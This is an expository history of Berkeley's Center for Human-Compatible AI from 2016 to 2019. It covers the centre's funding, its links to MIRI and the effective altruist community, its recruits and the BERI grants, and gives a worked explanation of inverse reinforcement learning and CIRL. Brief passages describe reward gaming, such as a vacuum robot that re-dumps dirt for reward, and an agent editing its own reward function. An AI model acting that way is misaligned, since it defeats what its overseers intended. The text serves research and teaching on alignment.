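# Who joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2016 to 2019, and how their backgrounds shaped its reward-learning research

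## The Berkeley centre in 2016 and the communities around it

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in August 2016 to study how to build AI systems that do what people want, including systems that might one day outperform people at most tasks. Much of its early work was on reward learning, which covers methods for inferring a person's preferences from evidence such as their behaviour, so that no programmer has to write them all down. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted nine faculty investigators, around thirty graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five.

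Berkeley was an unusual place to open such a centre in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the same problem for years outside any university, had its office in the city. The Bay Area was also home to much of the rationalist community, which formed around a few blogs on clear thinking, and to many effective altruists, who try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some of CHAI's early researchers had ties to these circles, but it is unclear whether this mix of communities explains the centre's results.

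### The launch and the money behind it

CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice dated 29 August 2016, announces a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy believed that Russell would not have announced a centre of this kind without substantial new money.

Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were Berkeley computer scientists who worked on robots. Tom Griffiths, a Berkeley professor of psychology and cognitive science, was the only one of the seven outside computer science. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. The list of possible research topics began with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell had helped to invent. It also included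 goals with half-defined terms such as "health" and "death", the inconsistency of human values, and trade-offs among people.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to build a field, and its grant paid for people more than for a fixed plan of research. It expected an academic centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. It also thought highly of Russell, who seemed to it more focused on the risks of AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Long-term funding would help him recruit. Two days after the announcement, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) printed a statement in which Russell hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs".

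The sum averages about $1.1 million a year, whereas Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation in the field reasonably good. The 50% forecast for such a modest target suggests that the funder was far from sure an academic safety centre would become established.

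Russell already had funding for himself and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; $280,000 from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had already committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but a decision was months away and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait.

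In 2014, Russell told GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, that research on AI risk lacked a technical framework, and that DARPA or the National Science Foundation would probably not fund it until someone supplied one (GiveWell, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). He proposed that about a dozen researchers go on retreat for a week or two, spend a few years publishing a framework and some results, and only then apply for a fully funded programme, but private donors provided money before these steps were complete.

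### MIRI, the rationalists and effective altruism

MIRI is the oldest of CHAI's neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it moved to the Bay Area in 2005. For several years it mostly wrote for the public and ran conferences. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. Its main programme, "Agent Foundations", concerns how an idealised reasoner ought to work. Its questions include what probability the reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that would take too long to check, and how it can reason reliably about a system much like itself. In May 2016 MIRI added a second programme, closer to ordinary machine learning.

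Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in the same year that it funded CHAI, and formed a very different opinion of it. It recommended a grant of $500,000, less than a tenth of CHAI's. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the award to August 2016, the month CHAI launched. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics had helped to assess five recent MIRI results. Open Philanthropy compared the combined results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. But Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing publicly and in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving machines the right goals, as early as 2001, when very few others did.

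Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of the association. If so, an academic might have taken an idea from MIRI without citing it. This makes influence hard to trace, because a missing citation could also mean that the academic had never read MIRI's work.

The rationalist community formed around the blog Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006, and LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members wrote about probability, cognitive bias and how to arrive at true beliefs. Yudkowsky also wrote about AI, and AI risk became one of the community's main interests. The closest thing it had to a school was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that began as an offshoot of MIRI and runs workshops on reasoning. Andrew Critch, one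 of CFAR's founders, later worked at CHAI. The community had no staff or research programme of its own, but by 2016 it provided AI safety with an audience and a supply of recruits. In the summer of 2015 MIRI and CFAR ran a three-week fellows programme, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) that this and MIRI's summer workshops had led directly to some of its newest hires.

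Effective altruism started differently, in large part through the work of philosophers at Oxford. Most of its causes, such as global health, poverty and the treatment of farmed animals, have nothing to do with computers. Its members became interested in AI out of concern for humanity's long-term survival, and by 2016 their largest contribution to the field was money. Open Philanthropy described both itself and MIRI as part of the effective altruism community. That community only partly overlapped with the rationalists, since a person could give to health charities on effective altruist grounds without ever reading LessWrong, and some rationalists did not consider themselves effective altruists.

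Russell knew these people before CHAI existed. At the start of 2015, he and Selman helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Soares reported that Russell became a research adviser to MIRI that June and Selman in July, so two of CHAI's eight founding professors were advising MIRI when the centre opened. Russell also spoke at the main effective altruism conference of 2015, and *MIRI's 2016 Fundraiser* (2016) lists him and Selman among the speakers at MIRI's three-week series on AI safety.

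The Puerto Rico meeting also led to a document on research priorities, which Soares described as "drawing heavily on MIRI's work". He was writing to raise money, so he had a reason to overstate MIRI's influence. Still, Russell co-wrote the document, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the priorities as a paper. Daniel Dewey gave his affiliation on the paper as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but by then he was Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI. These close ties make it very unlikely that Russell was unaware of MIRI's views. They don't show which way the ideas travelled, or whether the students who did much of CHAI's work had any such ties.

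### Rewards, beliefs and noisy choices

Russell described the problem that CHAI would work on in a short essay answering the 2015 annual question from Edge, an online magazine. This was the value alignment problem, or how to give a machine an objective that agrees with human values. "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", he wrote. AI researchers had concentrated on maximising an objective and left the choice of objective to others. They usually write the objective as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. If the rule omits something that people care about, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

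Russell's favourite comparison was King Midas. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted him as saying, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best plan is to keep dumping and cleaning up the same dirt for ever. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeated the example two months before CHAI opened.

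The technical terms are easier to follow with a household robot that brings its owner a drink each morning. Suppose she wants coffee and the robot's programmer knows it. The programmer can then describe the job as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

- a set of states (where the robot is, whether the cup is full);
- a set of actions (brew, carry, wait);
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
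- a reward function.

There is normally also a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 10, a spill is worth −20 and waiting is worth 0. If the robot spills one cup in twenty, carrying the coffee is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so it should carry it. If it spills two in five, carrying is worth −2, so it should wait.

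Now suppose the robot cannot tell whether its owner wants coffee or tea. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The robot has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility, and it revises the belief as evidence comes in. Ignoring spills, suppose the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If coffee and tea are equally likely, bringing coffee has an expected value of zero. If the robot can ask first, and bothering the owner subtracts 1, it gets 9. Asking is better until the robot is more than 95% sure of the answer.

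This robot asks questions because it is uncertain about what its owner wants, not because anyone programmed it to want to ask. In the Edge essay, Russell similarly suggested that a risk-averse machine with very broad initial beliefs about human values would talk to people at length before it did anything serious.

The robot might also learn by watching. On mornings when the owner makes her own drink, her choice is evidence about her reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the reward functions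 that would make a given policy the best one and gave three algorithms for the problem. They wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. Neither use is a safety problem in Russell's later sense. Abbeel, the future CHAI co-investigator, took up the first use with Ng in 2004, in work on what they called apprenticeship learning.

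That set of reward functions is nearly always large. An owner who makes coffee every day may love the taste, need to stay awake, or want to finish the tin. Even a reward function that gives zero to everything fits her behaviour, since no other behaviour would score higher. A robot that settles on the wrong explanation will do well until something changes, and then bring decaffeinated coffee to an owner who needs to stay awake. IRL methods therefore need an additional rule or prior belief to choose among the candidates.

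They also need a view on human error. If the robot assumes that its owner always picks what she likes best, then one cup of tea after a year of coffee leaves it with no consistent account of her at all. The usual remedy is to treat people as noisily rational: they choose better options more often, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. As a formula, the probability that a person whose preferences are θ takes action *a* is

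$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(a'))}$$

Here $Q_\theta(a)$ is the value of the action to that person, the sum is over all available actions, and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the assumption's use in IRL to papers from 2007 and 2008, so CHAI inherited it.

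As above, a coffee lover values coffee at 10 and tea at −10. If β is 0.05, she makes coffee on 73% of mornings and tea on the rest. If the gap between the drinks were 60 points instead of 20, she would make tea less than 5% of the time. The robot can use the same probabilities to infer a person's tastes from their choices. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be a coffee lover or a tea lover with the opposite values. After one morning of coffee, it puts the chance of a coffee lover at 73%. After three, the chance is just over 95%, so it can stop asking. If the person makes tea on the fourth morning, the chance falls to 88%, and the robot should ask again.

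The model is convenient, but it allows only for random mistakes. Russell conceded in the Edge essay that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and weakness of will causes systematic mistakes. Under this formula, an owner who drinks coffee late every evening and regrets it at three in the morning is indistinguishable from someone who likes late coffee, so the robot would keep bringing the coffee.

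### Whose question was it?

The tools on this list came out of universities. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since the 1990s and Abbeel had extended it, and both had found it without MIRI or LessWrong.

The origin of the worry that led researchers to put these technical tools to a new use is harder to trace. In the Edge essay, Russell credited Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others, with explaining how misaligned values and growing capability could together end in disaster. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and MIRI's *Our Team* has since listed Omohundro as an adviser. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began their paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 about building the wrong purpose into machines. Russell also told GiveWell that in the late 1990s, before MIRI existed, he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" and concluded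 from it that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of AI. The money that made the work possible came largely from effective altruists, but it did not determine what the work would be.

There are at least two possible accounts of how CHAI produced its results. In one, the communities around the centre supplied a problem that academics had ignored, the academics supplied the mathematics, and neither group would have got far alone. In the other, the results came mainly from a professor and his students, who continued their existing line of research with better funding and a larger audience.

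## Who joined between 2016 and 2019, and by what route

CHAI's eight founding professors already had their own research programmes, but their students wrote much of what the centre published. If MIRI, the rationalists or the effective altruists influenced that work, they did so most directly through the people who joined.

By the end of 2019, those who had joined included eighteen students, postdocs and engineers with biographies in CHAI's *Our People*, and Andrew Critch, whom the centre lists as a research scientist. These nineteen are not the whole group. Russell counted around thirty people in 2020, though six of them were PhD students who had joined only that autumn. CHAI usually gives the years of a student's whole PhD, and some students were at Berkeley well before the centre opened. The table shows the start of their PhDs in brackets.

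| Name | Joined CHAI | Role | Previous field | Documented route | Latest listed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2016 (PhD from 2013) | PhD student | Planning and robotics, MIT | Already a student of Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | Associate professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | 2016 (PhD from 2013) | PhD student | Control and robotics | Spring 2016 course, then the seminar | Assistant professor, Princeton |
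| Dorsa Sadigh | 2016 or 2017 (PhD from 2012) | PhD student | Control and robotics | Joint work with Dragan | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | No date given (PhD from 2015) | PhD student | Philosophy, sociology, political theory | None stated | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Vael Gates | 2016 | PhD student | Neuroscience and cognitive science | Student of Griffiths | Head of community, FAR AI |
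| Daniel Filan | 2016 | PhD student | Theory of AI agents, with Marcus Hutter | Student of Russell | Research manager, MATS |
| Michael Dennis | 2016 | PhD student | Theoretical computer science | None stated | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | PhD student | Mathematics and computer science, MIT | Student of Abbeel and Russell | Research scientist, Cruise |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 (earlier as an undergraduate) | PhD student | Computer science, Berkeley | Spring 2016 course, then undergraduate research | Research scientist, Meta |
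| Andrew Critch | 2017 | Research scientist | Mathematics, then trading and MIRI | On leave from MIRI | Chief executive, Encultured AI; part-time at CHAI |
| Karthika Mohan | 2017 | Postdoc | Causal inference, UCLA | None stated | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
| Rohin Shah | Autumn 2017 (PhD from 2014) | PhD student | Programming languages | Changed field to work on AI safety | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
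| Adam Gleave | 2017 | PhD student | Machine learning, Cambridge | None stated | Founder, FAR AI |
| Sam Toyer | 2018 | PhD student | Computer vision and planning, Australian National University | Student of Russell | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | PhD student | Undergraduate at Chicago | None stated | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Cody Wild | 2018 | Research engineer | Data science in industry | None stated | Research software engineer, Google |
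| Steven Wang | 2018 | Research engineer | Undergraduate at Berkeley | Careers guide, then internship | Master's degree, ETH Zurich (2023) |
| Lawrence Chan | By 2019 | PhD student | Computer science, logic and economics, Pennsylvania | None stated | Technical staff, METR |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019 | PhD student | None stated | Student of Abbeel and Trevor Darrell | Technical staff, OpenAI |

CHAI gives no starting year for Filan or Chan. Filan was in the second year of his PhD when Milli was in the first, so he must have started in 2016. Chan published a paper with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan in 2019.

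Most of the nineteen came from some part of computer science or engineering. The clear exceptions are Gates, Gilbert and Critch.

### Students who were already at Berkeley

Eight of the nineteen had studied at Berkeley before they joined CHAI. Hadfield-Menell matters most for the early results, because he was first author of the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). He had taken a master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who work on robot planning. He began his PhD at Berkeley three years before CHAI opened, so he did not come for a safety centre. His research took "a turn to focus more on AI safety" while he was there, according to CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of early student profiles. Neither CHAI nor Hadfield-Menell mentions MIRI or effective altruism in their short accounts of his career.

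Fisac and Sadigh came from control and robotics, where safety usually means keeping drones and cars from hitting things. Fisac worked on collision avoidance. Sadigh was in the lab of Shankar Sastry, a Berkeley engineer, and began working with Dragan because she wanted to include people formally in her models. By Russell's count, 12 of the 21 papers that Fisac wrote between July 2016 and September 2020 were directly related to CHAI's goals, as were 33 of Sadigh's 44. The count was probably generous, since Russell's examples of Sadigh's work include a paper on traffic congestion. But it also suggests that some roboticists had to change little to fit in, because work on self-driving cars already involved inferring what other drivers want.

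Gates, a neuroscience student of Griffiths, came to reward learning through an interest in how people infer each other's beliefs and intentions from their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is one mathematical model of that ability, and Gates helped Fisac and Hadfield-Menell bring such models into CIRL. In a second project, with Dragan, Griffiths and the Berkeley engineer Anant Sahai, Gates asked participants to mediate among several agents that wanted different things. The team tried to fit a quantitative model to the answers, which they hoped would provide a baseline of what people consider fair for judging the behaviour of future AI systems.

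Milli was still an undergraduate when they began working with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell on when a robot should disobey an order. Milli also built CHAI's website and ran it for a time. After interning at OpenAI in the summer of 2017, Milli stayed at Berkeley for a PhD.

Shah made the sharpest change of direction. He spent the first three years of his PhD under Ras Bodik, working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. He joined CHAI in autumn 2017, at the start of his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI does not explain what convinced him.

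### Newcomers

Gates, Filan, Dennis and Kurutach started their PhDs in the autumn of 2016. American universities take PhD applications the winter before, so all four applied to Berkeley before Russell announced the centre. They may have known of his interest in AI risk, and Filan very probably did.

Filan had already done AI safety research in 2016, when he worked with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised AI agents, and two others on whether an advanced system would rewrite its own goals to make them easier. Suppose the household robot could edit its reward function so that an empty cup counted as a delivered coffee. If it judged the edit by the new function, it would make the change, because every empty cup would earn full reward. If it judged the edit by its present function, it would foresee that its owner would get no coffee, and would leave its code alone. The group concluded that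 an agent avoids such changes exactly when it anticipates their consequences and evaluates them with its current goals. MIRI was asking similar questions about idealised reasoners, but Filan had done this work with an academic group.

At CHAI he turned first to economics, though he had not trained as an economist. He compared building an AI that serves its user to writing a contract to pay somebody for work, which economists study as the principal-agent problem. Hadfield-Menell, who was not an economist by training either, took up the same comparison and called his thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*.

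Of the others, Gleave had a master's degree in machine learning from Cambridge, and Dennis had worked in theoretical computer science. Chan had worked at the University of Pennsylvania on using machine learning to make predictions, with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Mohan came from UCLA, where Judea Pearl, the best-known theorist of causal inference, supervised her PhD.

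CHAI recruited for general technical ability. In an advertisement for postdocs from the autumn of 2016, it asked for a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics and a record of good publications, but did not require previous work on the control of AI. It offered postdocs considerable freedom in choosing projects and pointed candidates to related work by Google Brain, by the Future of Humanity Institute with DeepMind, and by MIRI.

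### Where they went

Open Philanthropy had funded the centre mainly to build a field, and by that standard the nineteen did well. Hadfield-Menell, Fisac, Sadigh and Mohan became professors. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. Hadfield-Menell joined MIT as an assistant professor in 2021 and is now an associate professor there, running an alignment research group.

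CHAI announced Shah's move to DeepMind together with the appointments of Hadfield-Menell and Fisac. Dennis also went to Google DeepMind, Milli to Meta, Toyer and Watkins to OpenAI, and Wild to Google. Five others work at AI safety nonprofits. Gleave founded FAR AI, where Gates is now head of community. Chan is at METR, which evaluates language models; Filan helps run MATS, which trains safety researchers; and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

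CHAI (2021) reported that Kurutach went to Cruise, a driverless-car company, and Wang to a master's programme in Zurich. Critch and Gilbert run companies. Critch describes himself as a full-time chief executive who still works about a day a week at CHAI, and he dates that figure to April 2022.

### MIRI, rationalist and effective altruist ties

The next table lists a person's connection to the rationalist or effective altruism communities only where that person, or an institution they belonged to, has stated it. Working on AI safety in Berkeley is not enough to count. Thirteen of the nineteen people have no entry in any column.

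| Name | Employed by MIRI | Rationalist ties | Interest in effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Research fellow from September 2015 | Co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality | Spoke at effective altruism conferences in 2013 and 2016 |
| Rohin Shah | – | Posted his newsletter on LessWrong | Ran groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington |
| Daniel Filan | – | – | CHAI describes him as interested in it |
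| Adam Gleave | – | – | Volunteered with 80,000 Hours |
| Steven Wang | – | – | Became interested in AI safety through the 80,000 Hours guide |
| Lawrence Chan | – | Blogs on LessWrong | – |
| **Total of 19** | **1** | **3** | **5** |

The count of one MIRI employee is the most reliable of these figures. Mohan is the only other postdoc or research scientist from these years on CHAI's list, and she came from UCLA, so there is no sign of a second recruit from MIRI at that level. One of the two early researchers who arrived with a doctorate had therefore come from MIRI.

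The number of people with rationalist ties depends on what counts as a tie. Critch helped found one of the community's main institutions. Shah and Chan are counted because they post on LessWrong, which by 2018 was an ordinary place to discuss AI safety. Under a stricter definition that excludes posting there, only Critch would count.

Effective altruism is the most common tie, though its strength varies. Shah ran two effective altruism groups, while Gleave and Wang are in the table only because of their links to 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers that do good. Gleave volunteered there sometime before September 2020, possibly years after he came to CHAI. The true number of people with this tie may well be higher than five, since academic biographies seldom list such interests. Filan, for example, is in the table only because of one sentence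 in a student profile.

None of these people was first author of the early papers on CIRL, the off-switch, obedience or inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and Milli were, and neither has an entry. Nor do Fisac and Gates, who worked on the first attempts to model people realistically in CIRL. This counts against the simplest form of the claim that the surrounding communities produced CHAI's results by supplying the researchers. But ideas can also travel in other ways. For example, a student can pick up a question from a supervisor with ties to MIRI, such as Russell, without knowing where it came from.

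### When Critch joined

Published accounts of Critch's move from MIRI give different dates. Critch (2016), in *Andrew J. Critch Resume*, wrote that he started as a research scientist at CHAI in February 2017. The 2016 date on the résumé must be a mistake, since the job began a year later. He also listed his MIRI research fellowship as current, and gave forty hours a week for each job. MIRI (2017) described the arrangement in its March 2017 newsletter as "a two-year stint" at CHAI, during which he would help launch the research programme.

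In March 2018, MIRI announced that Critch had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist. He had been on leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. His website lists him at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and at CHAI from 2017.

These dates are consistent if Critch changed employers in 2018 but kept doing the same work. He arrived at CHAI in February 2017, on leave from MIRI, and already used the title of research scientist. In March 2018 he gave up his position at MIRI and was appointed to the CHAI post outright, though he continued to advise his former colleagues.

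He was involved before February 2017. He spoke at a seminar on human-compatible AI in August 2016, the month CHAI opened, and that autumn's advertisement for postdocs listed him as the contact.

Critch was at Berkeley before he joined MIRI. He gave a talk to Griffiths's laboratory in 2012 and finished a PhD in mathematics at the university in 2013, on applications of algebraic geometry to statistical models. During the PhD he helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality. He then traded stocks at Jane Street in New York for over a year and returned to Berkeley in September 2015 to join MIRI. He therefore came to CHAI through the mathematics department and the rationalist community as well as MIRI. He brought research from MIRI with him, including a result on cooperation between programs that he began there and later took through peer review at CHAI.

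### How people found the centre

The earliest route was a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI", which Russell and Dragan taught in the spring of 2016, a few months before CHAI opened. Russell says the course got Fisac, one of the main early authors, interested in the centre's work. He also says that CHAI's courses drew in Milli, another main early author. Milli's paper on obedience came out in May 2017, and CHAI did not give its next course until the autumn of 2018, so the course that drew Milli in must also have been the 2016 one.

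A weekly seminar, which Fisac attended regularly, kept students in contact afterwards. By 2020 there were two seminars a week, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and speakers had come from OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and universities such as Toronto and MIT. Graduate students told CHAI that they learned even more from informal contact, including mentoring each other and sharing a building with Berkeley's other AI researchers.

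The annual workshop was more selective. CHAI chose participants recommended by previous attendees and added a few newcomers each year, which is a better way to gather people who already share a concern about AI than to reach those who don't. The first workshop took place on 5 and 6 May 2017, and Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives 28 and 29 April 2018 as the planned dates of the second. Attendance grew from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018 and 90 in 2019. Nobody on the roster is known to have joined because of a workshop, though the meetings would have let CHAI's students hear what other safety researchers were working on.

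CHAI at first ran its internships with MIRI, which advertised a summer research internship with both organisations in February 2017, six months after CHAI opened (MIRI 2017). CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine interns, each of whom pursued their own project with a PhD student as mentor. Two of them, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, co-authored Shah's 2019 paper on inferring preferences. Beth Barnes went on to DeepMind and Chris Cundy to a PhD at Stanford, while Alex Turner returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022. Another intern, Matthew Rahtz, wrote that he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". If his experience was typical, CHAI changed newcomers' opinions at least as much as they changed CHAI's.

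Wang is the only intern of these two years who is also on the roster, and he came by two routes. He became interested in AI safety through the 80,000 Hours career guide, and as a Berkeley undergraduate he had worked with Dragan and Fisac on predicting human movement. As an intern he worked with Hadfield-Menell on extending inverse reward design, then stayed on as an engineer.

Several CHAI students and staff also acted as "ambassadors" at the Effective Altruism Global conferences, where they talked to attendees interested in AI safety. They also talked to participants at MIRI's AIRCS workshops, which introduced computer scientists to AI risk. Russell reported these conversations as advice to people outside the centre, and he named no researcher who had joined as a result.

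The clearest recruit from these circles was Rosie Campbell, an administrator. She was an engineer at the BBC when she discovered effective altruism and its arguments for working on AI safety. She recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Rosie Campbell* that an adviser at 80,000 Hours had pointed her to a job at CHAI. She became CHAI's assistant director in October 2017.

As CHAI became better known, people could find it without these introductions. Berkeley's AI admissions committee, which included several CHAI professors, noticed more and more applicants naming the centre in their statements.

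### What BERI could buy

Researchers who joined the center needed help that the university was slow to provide. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which explains its first grant to the nonprofit of that name (BERI), Open Philanthropy gave its impression that academic institutions often have trouble spending money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI, which Critch incorporated in February 2017, avoided this problem by hiring people itself and lending their services to researchers.

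BERI hired an event coordinator for CHAI's first workshop because the centre organised it at short notice and partly outside office hours, when no university staff were available. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer. Milli, who had been looking after the website, told BERI that the developer usually finished requests the same day and needed almost no supervision, which left Milli more time to learn about AI safety.

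BERI could also hire people for a short trial more easily than a university could. It normally gave a contractor small projects for about two months before offering anything larger, and it expected to try several candidates for some roles.

BERI also argued that young researchers advance by publishing papers and get little credit for reproducing someone else's result or cleaning up code for others to use, while an engineer who plans to work in industry can be proud of that work. BERI therefore put at the top of its hiring list for CHAI a machine learning engineer who would release the centre's software, rebuild published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working programs. It also wanted an event coordinator, a Python developer, an illustrator and someone to typeset papers.

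At the time, BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant, a few contractors and about $50,000. It asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover a year and a half, with $162,490 for its own operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended that amount in July 2017.

A second grant, of $250,000, was only for machine learning engineers. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates it to January 2019. Open Philanthropy had concluded from talking to professors and students that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. A grant of $705,000 over two years followed in November 2019. Open Philanthropy divided it between one year of support for machine learning researchers whom BERI would hire and two years of support for CHAI.

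The three grants total $1,358,890, about a quarter of CHAI's founding grant. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who had written about research priorities with Russell, investigated all three. Open Philanthropy thus had a second way to support the centre, through BERI. It later gave another $1,126,160 this way for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to manage it.

The money's effect on the research is harder to determine. Wild and Wang joined CHAI as research engineers in 2018, but CHAI does not name their employer, so it is unclear whether BERI paid them. Wild co-authored Gleave and Dennis's 2020 paper on how an opponent can defeat a trained AI player by behaving in ways that look random. BERI employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at CHAI. BERI had told Open Philanthropy that its engineers would help CHAI develop virtual assistant software, but in 2020 Russell still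 listed personal digital assistants among possible future applications.

BERI proposed to judge its success mainly by whether the researchers felt satisfied and supported, which was not a strict test. It also planned to keep private records of such things as the hours its contractors worked. Because Critch was both the head of BERI and a researcher at CHAI, he could easily see what CHAI needed, but BERI was not an independent judge of how much it had helped.

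BERI, a nonprofit founded by one of CHAI's researchers, also supported organisations other than CHAI. In September 2017 it began a separate grants programme, to which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $5 million that December. By March 2018 the programme had awarded $200,000 to MIRI and $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Most of the $1 million was to help the Center buy a permanent venue, and $100,000 was for rebuilding LessWrong. BERI was therefore funding rationalist organisations while effective altruist money was helping to pay for CHAI's engineers.

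## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, written before the centre opened

The best-known of CHAI's early results, a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), appeared online on 9 June 2016, almost twelve weeks before the centre launched. Hadfield-Menell wrote it with his three advisers, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and all four were already at Berkeley. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is.

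Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treated CIRL as the base case of a larger family called assistance games. Other assistance games allow for complications such as a person who is still finding out what she likes.

### What ordinary IRL leaves out

A robot that uses ordinary IRL pursues the reward function it infers as if it were its own. If it sees its owner fetch a cup of coffee every morning, it concludes that having coffee is good and fetches a cup for itself. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot that learned from someone's whole morning would also wash its own face. He thought this was a minor fault. A designer can fix it by hand, by making the reward function count only the coffee that reaches the owner.

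The assumption that people never teach is a bigger problem. IRL treats behaviour as if the person did not know a robot was watching and acted only for immediate reward. Someone who quickly makes coffee from a tin that is already open gives the robot little to learn from. If she wants it to take over the job, she should show it where the spare tins are and what to do when the machine runs dry, even though neither gets her a drink any sooner. A robot running ordinary IRL would misread the lesson and infer that she values opening cupboards for its own sake.

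Ordinary IRL has the same difficulty with speech. An owner who asks for coffee at seven is trying to change what the robot will do, but IRL treats her request as behaviour to explain and copy. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that under this approach the owner could not describe her goals in words, and could only show the robot how she would like it to talk.

### The game, part by part

CIRL deals with both faults by putting the robot into the model as a second player. The result is a Markov decision process with two sets of actions and a reward that one player cannot see:

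$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The superscript H stands for the human and R for the robot. The parts are:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players can see;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to each player, which may be quite different;
- $T$, the chance of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- $\Theta$, the set of things the human might want, each of which is a value of θ;
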